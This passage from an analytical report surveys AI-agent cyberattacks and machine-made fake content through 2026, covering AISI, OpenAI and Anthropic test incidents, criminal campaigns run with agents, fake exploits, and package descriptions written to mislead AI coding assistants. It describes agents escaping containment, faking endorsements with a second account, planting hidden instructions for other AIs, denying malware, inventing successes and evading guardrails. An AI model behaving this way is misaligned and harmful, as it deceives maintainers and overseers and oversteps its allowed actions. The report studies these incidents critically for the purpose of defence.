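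The most serious run lasted about 34 hours, according to AISI's technical account, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, and found a project it mistakenly thought was connected to its task. It then submitted malicious code to the project, presented as a fix. The volunteers or staff who maintain the project would have had to approve the change before it could reach users.

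The agent then faked support for the change. It created a second GitHub account, posing as another person, to endorse it. It emailed both maintainers under invented names. It filed a false bug report with hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that read it, and left a fake automated message telling other agents that the change had been approved. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then had its second account claim to have checked the code independently. Its reasoning shows it planned to delay this comment by a few minutes so the two accounts would not look coordinated.

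A maintainer refused the code. Somebody else was suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment but to nothing of value. AISI found no real-world harm.

Of all the cases, this one has the most fabricated content aimed at people, and the agent needed no hacking skill to produce it. The maintainer still refused, because anyone could read the code itself, and one endorsement from an unknown account, however well written, was no reason to ignore it. The code gave the maintainer an independent check, of the kind that made falsified solar data much less effective in Xia's simulations. AISI nevertheless calls the margin narrow in several of the cases, because it depended on somebody being alert, and many maintainers are busy. One refusal does not show how often other maintainers would refuse.

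Another agent left public messages offering to work with any agent attempting the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, which means a fake identity can outlast the run that created it. This resembles the message board at OpenAI on a much smaller scale.

### AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra

Models are easier to compare in simulations than in real incidents, because each real incident involved a different task and different mistakes. In simulation results that AISI published on 28 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

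Astra is the better hacker and may get further when it tries, so this result doesn't necessarily mean it is more willing to attack. We also can't learn from a simulation how often Astra would attack a real supplier while working for an ordinary customer, or whether Astra would fool a real maintainer.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, and each time they did, they had first correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore doesn't show what they would do if they were sure a target was real, or if they mistook a real target for a simulated one.

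### How much the test conditions explain

None of the models had its normal safeguards. OpenAI believes the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The companies made these judgements themselves after the incidents, but their conclusions are plausible because the agents were openly hacking for hours or days.

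The three organisations lost control of their agents in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them. Anthropic's agents were connected to the internet by mistake and told they had no access. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose but, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. Of the three cases, only OpenAI's is evidence that agents can escape containment.

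Hard or impossible tasks recur in these incidents. Of the tasks that agents discussed on OpenAI's message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved. Some of AISI's runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) concluded from AISI's published prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any, and compared them to a genie that grants a wish too literally. This interpretation fits AISI's case better than OpenAI's, where many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. It doesn't fully explain AISI's case, since agents in some runs with correct instructions behaved the same way.

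McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents mostly reflect poor containment and that the outcome still depends on familiar security measures. This is persuasive as advice to anyone running such tests. As an assessment of the agents' abilities, it leaves out that the agents already had the skill to attack, and the test conditions only gave them an opportunity and a reason. Hugging Face's systems had real flaws, and real systems installed the package. A criminal can reproduce most of these conditions by giving an open-weight model internet access and a difficult goal.

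The break-in was probably not a publicity stunt, because Hugging Face detected it independently and went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Some commentators suspected a stunt, according to Pinsent Masons, and AI companies do benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

The test conditions matter far more for estimating how often this will happen without an attacker behind it. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training, mostly unrelated to hacking, and found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. In a deliberately faulty hacking test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent.

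## Criminal and state-backed intrusions run with AI agents

Criminals and spies want their AI agents to attack real organisations, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did not, so these attacks don't depend on an accident or misunderstanding. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, some of these attackers gave their agents more and more of the work, until they supplied little more than a type of target and a few words of instruction. Humans still chose to attack, so none of these cases meets the strictest reading of the strong claim. But the cases show that people have so far used agents that can break in mostly for theft.

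### Spies who approved each stage

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

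Another attacker had already used Claude Code that year to extort at least 17 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025), the agent looked for vulnerable systems, stole data and studied the victims' finances to work out how much ransom to demand. Anthropic says people still directed that operation closely. People were less involved in GTG-1002's campaign.

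The group's operators entered a target into a control program they had built. The program split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary ones anyone can download, and the group mainly wrote code to connect them to Claude.

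People decided whether to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and the operator took five to twenty minutes to choose what to steal.

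Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but did not publish the calculation. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the human share may leave out work that people did elsewhere. The figure also measures effort rather than control, since an operator who spends only ten minutes on an attack can still call it off.

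Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent can easily catch a false password by trying it, but it's harder for it to notice that it has overestimated a file's value.

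Critics complained that Anthropic gave outsiders no way to check its account. Security companies usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as the attackers' internet addresses and fingerprints of their files, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none and did not name the victims. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic is the only source for the share of work done by AI, and a report that its model can do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers" is also a kind of advertisement. But Anthropic admitted in the report that its safeguards failed for a time and that the model was unreliable, which it would have left out if the report were purely an advertisement.

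### Over 100 companies for about $5,000

A year later, an outside researcher, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, was able to watch such a campaign as it happened. He searched the internet for copies of Cairn, a free program that coordinates several AI agents, that users had left open to anyone. From about 2 October 2026, he found roughly two dozen that criminals were using. NDTV carried a Reuters report on the busiest of these criminals, a Chinese-speaking hacker. Reuters identified the hacker's victims by independently reviewing the Cairn activity.

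The hacker had started on 25 September with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions outlined the hacker's preferred methods in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the engine maker Cummins and the appliance company SharkNinja. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign, which seemed to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code, had used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

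That is about $50 per success, counting the money spent on failures, or about $4 per site attempted. At 23 hours each, a hundred successes would take more than three months if done one after another, but the agents finished within weeks because they worked on many sites at once. About one attempt in twelve succeeded, which is enough for a thief who doesn't care which shops he breaks into. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* gives a similar rate, around 10 per cent, as typical of the AI hacking tools that NorForge followed.

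Some of the work was skilled. When the agents found no weakness in one large company's main public application, they searched public records for other systems connected with it. They found a control panel with a subtle flaw and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run their own commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly thirty years, had previously assumed that such agents needed at least some supervision.

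The victims' accounts were much less dramatic. SharkNinja said the hack had hit a separate site that held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a reported attack on a website that a supplier ran for it. Deere had taken "necessary remediation actions" and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, and the other companies did not reply. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken, if any.

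Of more than 100 companies, four acknowledged an incident and a fifth was looking into one. Companies have good reason to play down a break-in, but the attackers' logs may also be exaggerated, because an AI agent wrote at least some of the claims of success. The acknowledgements make it unlikely that the agents invented the whole list, but they don't show that the agents got from the websites into the companies' internal networks, where the accounts and customer records usually are.

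An attacker who can run commands on a web server can often change its pages, so even a manufacturer's support site could be used to plant false information. Customers have little reason to doubt a safety instruction they find there. Neither Reuters nor the victims reported any changes to the pages.

Other Cairn users did go after valuable data. One stole a large number of credit card records, and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. The Israeli company Gambit Security separately documented a series of attacks in which AI agents helped break into 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 card records.

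Better defences could stop the same tool. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an attack on Perplexity, an AI search company, using Cairn in late October and early November. The agent used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 relay addresses, and once sent 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. When Perplexity blocked one method, the agent tried another. After two weeks it had reached no internal services, private customer data or platform secrets. This account comes from Perplexity, which credits one of its own products with detecting the attack. The attacker's server also held files on two other companies, where the agents reportedly obtained cloud credentials. The aim was to run expensive AI models at someone else's expense.

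### One product, hundreds of servers

The attacker in the PaperCut campaign of August 2026 broke into more organisations than the Cairn user did, and much faster, because the victims all ran the same software. NDTV's article on Google's research cites figures from GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, running on OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model, to break into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker stole passwords from 280 victims, and operating system or wider network secrets from 147 of them.

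The operation went from an empty workspace to running commands on the first real victim's systems in just under four hours. Once the wider campaign began, it compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The four hours are better evidence of what AI contributed. Any simple script can send a finished exploit to a list of addresses, and criminals were doing that long before language models existed. Writing and testing the exploit used to take an expert, and the agents helped with that work.

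Defenders had little time to install the fix. According to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, researchers had used AI to make working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day, and the attack on hundreds of organisations came four days later.

### An operator who typed "Go on"

Operation Snowball, a campaign named by the security research group Malbear Labs, gives the best view of how little an operator may have to do. While checking the internet for unprotected folders, Malbear found the attacker's working directory, which held more than 70 transcripts of an AI agent's sessions and the reports the agent had written. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent spent over two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations hosted on its data centre and cloud systems.

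The agent ran on a DeepSeek model with a prompt of about 78,000 characters, which instructed the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts. The operator checked in only occasionally, with short messages such as "Go on" and "Stop", but still set a range of addresses to attack, put three internal machines off limits and asked about flaws the agent had listed.

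The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in its software in August, then got further using flaws that had been public since 2013 and 2020. When security software blocked one of its attempts, the agent changed its approach without being told to. When the software blocked a tool for carrying hidden traffic, the agent wrote a replacement. The Fudan University team had seen similar persistence from agents in a simulated network, but this agent persisted for two weeks inside a working company.

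According to Malbear, the transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's account directory. But the claim that it reached subscribers' billing records and millions of patient records comes from the agent's own reports. Such reports are weak evidence unless verified, because Claude invented successes when GTG-1002 used it. In its post, Malbear does not say whether it checked the agent's claims with any victim, how much data left the network, or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations.

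The agent said that the patient database still used its default password. If its claim about the records is true, it may have been able to change them as well as read them. That would have put it close to the position Mirsky's team needed to alter a patient's scan. Nothing in the published account suggests that it tried to change a record.

An attacker doesn't need much skill to break into systems with AI agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from a server. The attacker often gave only vague requests, and Claude did the rest, including researching exposed services, writing exploits and collecting passwords. The attacker easily got around most of the guardrails.

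But an agent can act largely on its own and still achieve less than its operator. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who controlled a DeepSeek agent through Telegram messages. The agent chose targets, looked for their flaws, found tools and started attacks without human help, but the confirmed damage came from exploits the hacker ran by hand.

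### Cases that governments have confirmed

Government agencies have also begun to report such attacks. They have less commercial interest in the subject but usually give fewer details. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) covers Switzerland's first five confirmed cases. Florian Schütz, who directs the country's National Cyber Security Centre, said on 26 November that attackers using AI agents had succeeded in four of them. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption.

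The agency has not named the victims or said which tools the attackers used, and it does not know who the attackers were. Its advisory named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples of agents that people can access over the internet. Switzerland counts electricity, drinking water and telecommunications suppliers as critical infrastructure, but an electricity company also has an office network, so attackers could have broken into one without reaching the equipment that controls the supply.

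Four of the five reported attacks succeeded, but five cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such attacks work. The organisations reported the attacks voluntarily, and a company may never notice an attack that fails. In its first notice, two days earlier, the agency had said that the agents succeeded in every known case. It did not explain why the count changed.

Italy's incident response team says that in campaigns it observed directly, agents broke into many systems within a few hours. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. These statements make it very unlikely that the security companies are describing only a few isolated cases, but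 they do not show how much the agents decided for themselves.

### What Google said in September and in November

In April 2026, Google had not yet widely observed mass attacks that agents ran by themselves, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the exploit first.

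Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* quotes Google in September as not yet having seen attackers "deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". Yet the same research described a campaign that came close. A thief who had broken into a company's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot from there to plan, build and run the campaign in less than six hours. The agents scanned for flaws, fixed their own technical problems and changed addresses without manual help, and the campaign captured thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

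On 16 November Google reported exploit_agent, the system that turned newly released security updates into attacks. NDTV quotes Google as saying that attackers had, for the first time, used AI to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with no human involved. The September statement was therefore out of date within about two months, at least for finding and exploiting flaws.

Some news reports went further than Google. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage. Google's quoted sentence covers only discovery and exploitation, after which an intruder still has to explore the network, find something valuable and take or change it. The server did hold scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that give an attacker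 remote control of a web server, but their presence does not establish that the AI decided when to use them. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* says that Google distinguished what it had observed from attacks that are autonomous at every stage.

The server also held data stolen from victims but, as NDTV points out, Google does not explicitly link this data to any exploit that exploit_agent wrote. Google also does not name the victims or say how many there were, though the data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. A Russian-language note in a configuration file called the system a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still testing it.

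Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee was more definite. She says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the attacker used language models to find the flaw, write the exploit and use it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". If she was describing confirmed results, the system broke into at least one organisation. The most reasonable conclusion is that exploit_agent automated the steps from a security update to a break-in and probably succeeded at least once, while the system, its operator or both may have carried out the theft.

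In the summer of 2026, Symantec captured an AI agent's instructions using a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service, whose computing power the attackers wanted to use. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including breaking into systems, stealing passwords and reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned. The honeypot did not run the attackers' tools, so the capture does not show whether the agent could do these things.

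### Zero-day counts

Google also counts the zero-days that attackers exploit. The average was 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would come about once in 37 years. Chance would produce such months more often than that, because zero-days do not turn up independently. One attacker may use several in the same campaign, as Stuxnet's makers did, and then a single discovery raises the count by four or five.

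The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find unknown flaws, but the counts do not show which exploits AI helped to write, and more thorough detection would also raise the counts. Unlike the flaws counted here, those that exploit_agent attacked were n-days, meaning they were already known. It worked from published updates, so an organisation that installed its updates promptly would have been safe. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, argues that attackers still mostly exploit known weaknesses, but now do so faster and on a larger scale.

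### Theft, access, disruption and false data

The outcomes of these campaigns fall into four groups: theft, lasting access, disruption and false data. The table leaves out results for which an AI agent's own claim is the only evidence.

| Campaign | Theft | Lasting access | Disruption | False data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Yes, at a handful of organisations | Yes, probably passed on to other teams | None reported | A backdoor account |
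| PaperCut | Passwords from 280 victims | Administrator control in at least one network | None reported | None reported |
| Cairn attacks on online shops | Not established | Not established | None reported | None reported |
| Operation Snowball | Credentials, keys and account data | Over two weeks of activity | None reported | None reported |
| Swiss cases | Not stated | Not stated | No major disruption | Not stated |
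| exploit_agent | Stolen data on the server, not tied to the AI | Tools for it on the server | None reported | None reported |

Theft is the most common confirmed result, and much of what the attackers stole was passwords and keys, which they can sell or use to break into other systems. Disruption is rarer. The UK's NCSC says some AI-assisted attacks since September have caused downtime on internet-connected services, but it isn't clear whether the attackers intended this or overloaded the systems by accident.

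No one has reported an agent leaving behind a false balance, medical result or sensor reading in any of these campaigns. The closest case is a backdoor account in Anthropic's example of a database theft, where Claude created a new user so that the group could return. The victim's system then treated a record of a nonexistent user as genuine. This was a small injection of false data, but its purpose was access, and it worked without anyone having to believe anything about the user.

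Attackers linked to North Korea did something similar at cryptocurrency companies, which they had entered by posing as recruiters. To keep their access, they changed a settings file in the companies' internal code so that starting Claude Code would also download a backdoor. They had AI-made photographs for the recruiters' profiles, but Google does not report that an agent changed the file by itself.

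People do falsify readings in attacks on infrastructure. A Chinese news digest, *2026-04-08 AI创业新闻* (2026), reproduces an FBI warning from April about hackers linked to Iran who attacked industrial controllers in the United States. The hackers manipulated the displayed data, and some of the attacks disrupted operations and cost the victims money. The FBI does not mention AI. False data is rare in the AI campaigns, but that can't be because no attacker wants it.

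A more likely explanation is that current tools are better suited to theft. If the victim discovers the break-in the next morning, a thief still has the card numbers, but a forger has probably failed because the victim will check the records. Google says that the agent frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. An instruction of fewer than 100 characters also has little room to specify which records to falsify or how.

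False data may also be more common than the reports suggest, because it works best when nobody notices it. Investigators can search criminal forums for stolen passwords, but not for altered figures in a company's accounts. This objection is strong for the Swiss cases, about which the public knows almost nothing. It is weaker for Operation Snowball, because Malbear had more than 70 transcripts from the attacker's side, and an order to change records would probably have appeared in them.

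### A record made by careless attackers

Much of this evidence exists because attackers made mistakes. The users of Cairn left their control panels open, and Operation Snowball's operator left the working directory unprotected. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. It also found an open server, part of a system called Recon, where criminals were managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets. Anthropic found GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's own service.

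A careful attacker could avoid all of this by locking the server and running an open-weight model on private hardware. Such attackers are largely missing from the known cases. They probably include the best-funded state groups, and they are the most likely to have the patience and inside knowledge needed to falsify records. The known cases are therefore a better guide to how hurried thieves use AI agents than to how an intelligence service would.

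The bias may also make attacks look more autonomous than they usually are. Operators who leave a folder unprotected may also be more likely to type "Go on" and let the agent work unsupervised. An operator who reads every result and approves every step would get less press coverage and would be less likely to leave 70 transcripts in public.

A hacked company can confirm that someone broke in, but unless it finds the attacker's tools, it has to infer from speed and behaviour that an AI agent did the work. It can seldom tell what a human approved. Attackers' files contain detailed evidence of the AI's role but uncertain claims about the damage. The evidence for the Cairn campaign is more convincing than most because Reuters could compare the hacker's activity with answers from a few of the victims. The Hugging Face break-in is better documented still, because investigators had the agents' transcripts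 and the victim had its own record of the attack.

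## Machine-made fake content in systems open to the public

False data is rare in the known AI break-ins but much more common on services that let almost anyone publish, where no break-in is needed. GitHub gives an account to anyone with an email address. PyPI and npm, the package registries for Python and JavaScript, publish new packages without human review, which is how an Anthropic model got a malicious package onto PyPI during a test.

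The forger still has to get past account checks, and moderators may remove the content later. Getting attention is usually the hardest problem, since most of what people upload gets hardly any readers. Language models make content almost free to produce, but they don't bring in readers. A count of fake articles, projects or accounts therefore measures only an operation's volume. Its effect depends on how many people or programs treated the content as real, ran the code or changed what they did, and few sources have measured that.

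### False exploits after the PHP fixes

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP fixed two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws were decades old. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), researchers at the security company Wiz say that frontier AI models had made it much easier to prove the flaws were exploitable.

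According to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*, non-working, apparently AI-written exploits were circulating before the fixes came out, when little more than the flaws' reference numbers had leaked. Hundreds more followed the fixes.

Defenders had to check the fakes because real exploits existed too. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Adel Karimi, of Perplexity, recorded attackers using the flaws to run commands on honeypots. Attempted attacks reached the millions shortly after disclosure, though nobody had yet publicly linked a breach to them.

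Fastly's *PHP2Shell* describes about 250,000 requests that the website-security company recorded in about 32 hours from tools with "PHP2Shell" in their names. About a third of the requests carried labels such as "authorized exposure check". An attacker can give a tool any name or label, so these figures don't show how many servers faced a working attack.

No one has published how many hours defenders lost to the false PHP exploits, but Peterson (2026) measured the wider problem in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*. His employer, the security company VulnCheck, reviews public exploits to decide which are genuine. By mid-August 2026 it had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, working about 40 per cent faster than in 2025. It accepted about 45 per cent of those on GitHub, compared with about 51 per cent in earlier years. Reviewers therefore have to go through about 13 per cent more GitHub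 projects to find the same number of usable exploits.

VulnCheck most often rejected projects because they contained no exploit, and many of these were long AI-written summaries. The second most common reason was fake AI-written code. In one example, an attacker could reach the flaw only through a particular kind of encryption, but the supposed exploit used no encryption. A specialist can see this quickly, but somebody unfamiliar with the flaw might not.

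Few users gave the fake projects a star, GitHub's version of a "like", which suggests that few were fooled. This is weak evidence, because people who run a fake have no particular reason to star it. Peterson also points out that many commercial security products treat exploits from GitHub as signs of risk without checking them. A fake could therefore make a company fix the wrong flaw first, even if nobody there had read it.

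Fake exploits predate current AI. Information Security Buzz's *Thousands Of Fake PoC Exploits In GitHub Repositories Deliver Malware* describes research from Leiden University that found signs of malicious intent in 10.3 per cent of 47,313 exploit projects, not counting harmless fakes. People still make some of the more dangerous ones. Хакер's *Малварь ChocoPoC распространяется под видом фальшивых эксплоитов* (2026) reports on a campaign that used at least seven fake exploits to infect security researchers with a program that steals passwords and files. The malicious code was in a package that the exploit installed, so a quick look at the exploit itself did not reveal it. Spanish command names and small mistakes suggested that a person had written the code.

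That package had about 2,400 downloads, an unknown number of which led to infections. Even so, those seven projects may have done more damage than hundreds of AI-written fakes that failed to run.

### Software descriptions aimed at AI assistants

Programmers build software largely from packages that other people wrote, and they increasingly let an AI coding assistant choose which packages to use. The assistant relies heavily on each package's description, which the publisher writes. An attacker can therefore try to influence the choice through a package's description, without gaining access to the assistant.

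ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that a group called TeamPCP altered package descriptions in this way, and that assistants then recommended malicious software to developers. ITPro does not give the number of developers who installed it.

TeamPCP's wider campaign shows that an attack's volume can be a poor guide to its effect. According to The Next Web, the group put malicious code into more than 1,000 packages in under four months, which together had roughly 500 million downloads a week. Yet the group had extorted only about $90,000. The download figure measures the packages' popularity, not how many people received a malicious version. The $90,000 may also understate the harm, because researchers think the group mainly wanted chaos and notoriety.

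ReversingLabs, a company that scans software for malicious code, followed a smaller campaign that it attributes to a North Korean group. The attackers published 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months. Some were harmless-looking bait for people writing cryptocurrency software. Installing the bait also installed a second package, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages, the attackers released a copy under another name the same day and pointed the bait to it. The bait stayed online and kept any reputation it had built up.

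The attackers used AI to write much of this. One description still contained the model's offer to disguise that file as well. ReversingLabs believes that the detailed descriptions were meant for AI agents and fooled them more often than they fooled people. It found only two real uses. In one, an AI agent reported using a bait package to create a cryptocurrency. In the other, someone added the bait to a trading program in a change that named Claude Opus as co-author. That record doesn't show whether Claude or the programmer chose the package. These two cases make the technique plausible but don't establish that it works better on AI agents than on people.

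Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) tested AI assistants directly. Island, which sells a secure web browser to companies, had found about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects from one operation. More than 800 posed as add-ons for AI assistants, such as programs that connect an assistant to email or a database. The operators copied genuine projects and created developer profiles that differed from real ones by as little as one character.

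When Island asked for a free add-on for Walmart's data, Gemini listed a malicious project first and ChatGPT called it the best place to start. For a different request, Claude Code recommended a genuine project but gave a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, Claude Code examined the malicious project more closely and refused to recommend it. Island did not publish how often each outcome occurred, and a request for a free, obscure add-on gives an assistant few good projects to choose from.

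Island also counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the projects. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* notes that not all of them led to infections. Download counters include downloads by security scanners and other automatic programs, and a person who downloads a file may never open it. Most of the operation wasn't aimed at AI assistants, so the total doesn't measure how well the add-ons deceived them.

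It is unclear how much AI contributed to this volume. Trend Micro's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* found that an earlier campaign spreading the same malware used AI-written text to make its projects look genuine, but copying an existing project doesn't require AI. Automation does let attackers publish quickly. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports a separate attack that published more than 700 malicious packages in 48 hours. Some of the package names may have come from a language model. Attackers use such names in the hope that a coding assistant will invent the same one and install their package.

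### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material, much of it machine-translated, in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that the network's English-language site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month.

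The American Sunlight Project suggested the articles might be meant for software instead. Developers could collect them as training data, or chatbots could find them when searching the web to answer a question. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 per cent of their answers, and seven of the ten cited the network's articles.

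Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. Of the answers they collected from four chatbots, 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. The chatbots mostly cited these sites when asked about obscure claims that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that a shortage of good sources explained the results better than successful manipulation.

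The studies' different questions probably explain much of the difference between their results. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated a person trying to spread the claim, so its 33 per cent is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see. The network can still do harm if Alyukov and colleagues' explanation is right, because somebody who invents a story can be fairly sure that no reputable outlet has covered it, and can then fill that gap in coverage with thousands of copies.

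The results also don't show whether the articles affected the models' training. A chatbot that cites an article has probably found it through a search, and removing the site from the search results would solve that problem. Influence through training would be harder to undo. The experiments with 250 poisoned documents provide little evidence of such influence, because they made models produce gibberish rather than repeat false news stories. Both studies also tested chatbots that their developers have since replaced.

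### Swarms of AI accounts

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that AI agents will make influence operations more effective as well as larger. Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same time. In a swarm, each agent would have a lasting identity and remember earlier conversations. With little human supervision, the agents would join real communities, write different posts in support of a common aim, and adjust their messages based on what worked.

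On this view, the main danger is a false impression of agreement. People judge what is normal or true partly by how many others seem to believe it, and they assume those people formed their opinions independently. A thousand accounts run by one system provide no more evidence than one account, but a reader can't easily tell that they share a source. It is similarly hard to tell when data from many solar panels all comes through one company's servers.

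Parts of such a swarm already exist. Help Net Security describes a platform that Google investigated in August 2026, built to automate entire influence campaigns on regional politics in Europe and the Middle East. The platform prompted models to copy local slang and make deliberate typing mistakes. It also added grain and uneven lighting to generated images to make them look like smartphone photographs. On the platform a contractor was building for more than 100,000 accounts, language models would imitate ordinary browsing for a while before an account posted anything political, in order to get past account checks. Google's findings cover what these platforms were built to do, but don't include how many people changed their minds.

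Simon, Altay and Mercier set out the main argument against such fears in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argue that false content was already cheap and plentiful before generative AI, and that most people see little of it because they don't look for it. In their view, making more of it doesn't increase demand, and making it more realistic adds little because crude fakes already satisfy the people who want to believe them. A message tailored to one person also still has to reach that person.

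Measurements since then support the argument about reach better than the argument about persuasion. In June 2025 Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that the influence operations it had caught using its models had not generally gained more engagement by using AI. The Pravda network's tiny readership is consistent with this. But when people talk to a chatbot, it can change their views. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris with Americans who leaned towards Donald Trump. These participants moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, several times the effect earlier studies had measured for campaign advertisements. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

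*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments, with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive, so an operator doesn't need detailed files on each voter. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its arguments with facts and evidence, helped much more but also tended to make its claims less accurate.

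The participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, so the chatbot had their attention for several minutes, but people on a social network can scroll past an account's posts. A swarm might get their attention by joining a small community and taking part for months, and counting clicks on its posts would miss much of its influence. No published study has measured a real swarm doing this, so the *Science* article is best read as a plausible warning about the next few years. In the nearest observed case, which was much smaller, the agent in AISI's tests endorsed its own code from a second account, without success.

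### Fake recruiters and other ways into closed systems

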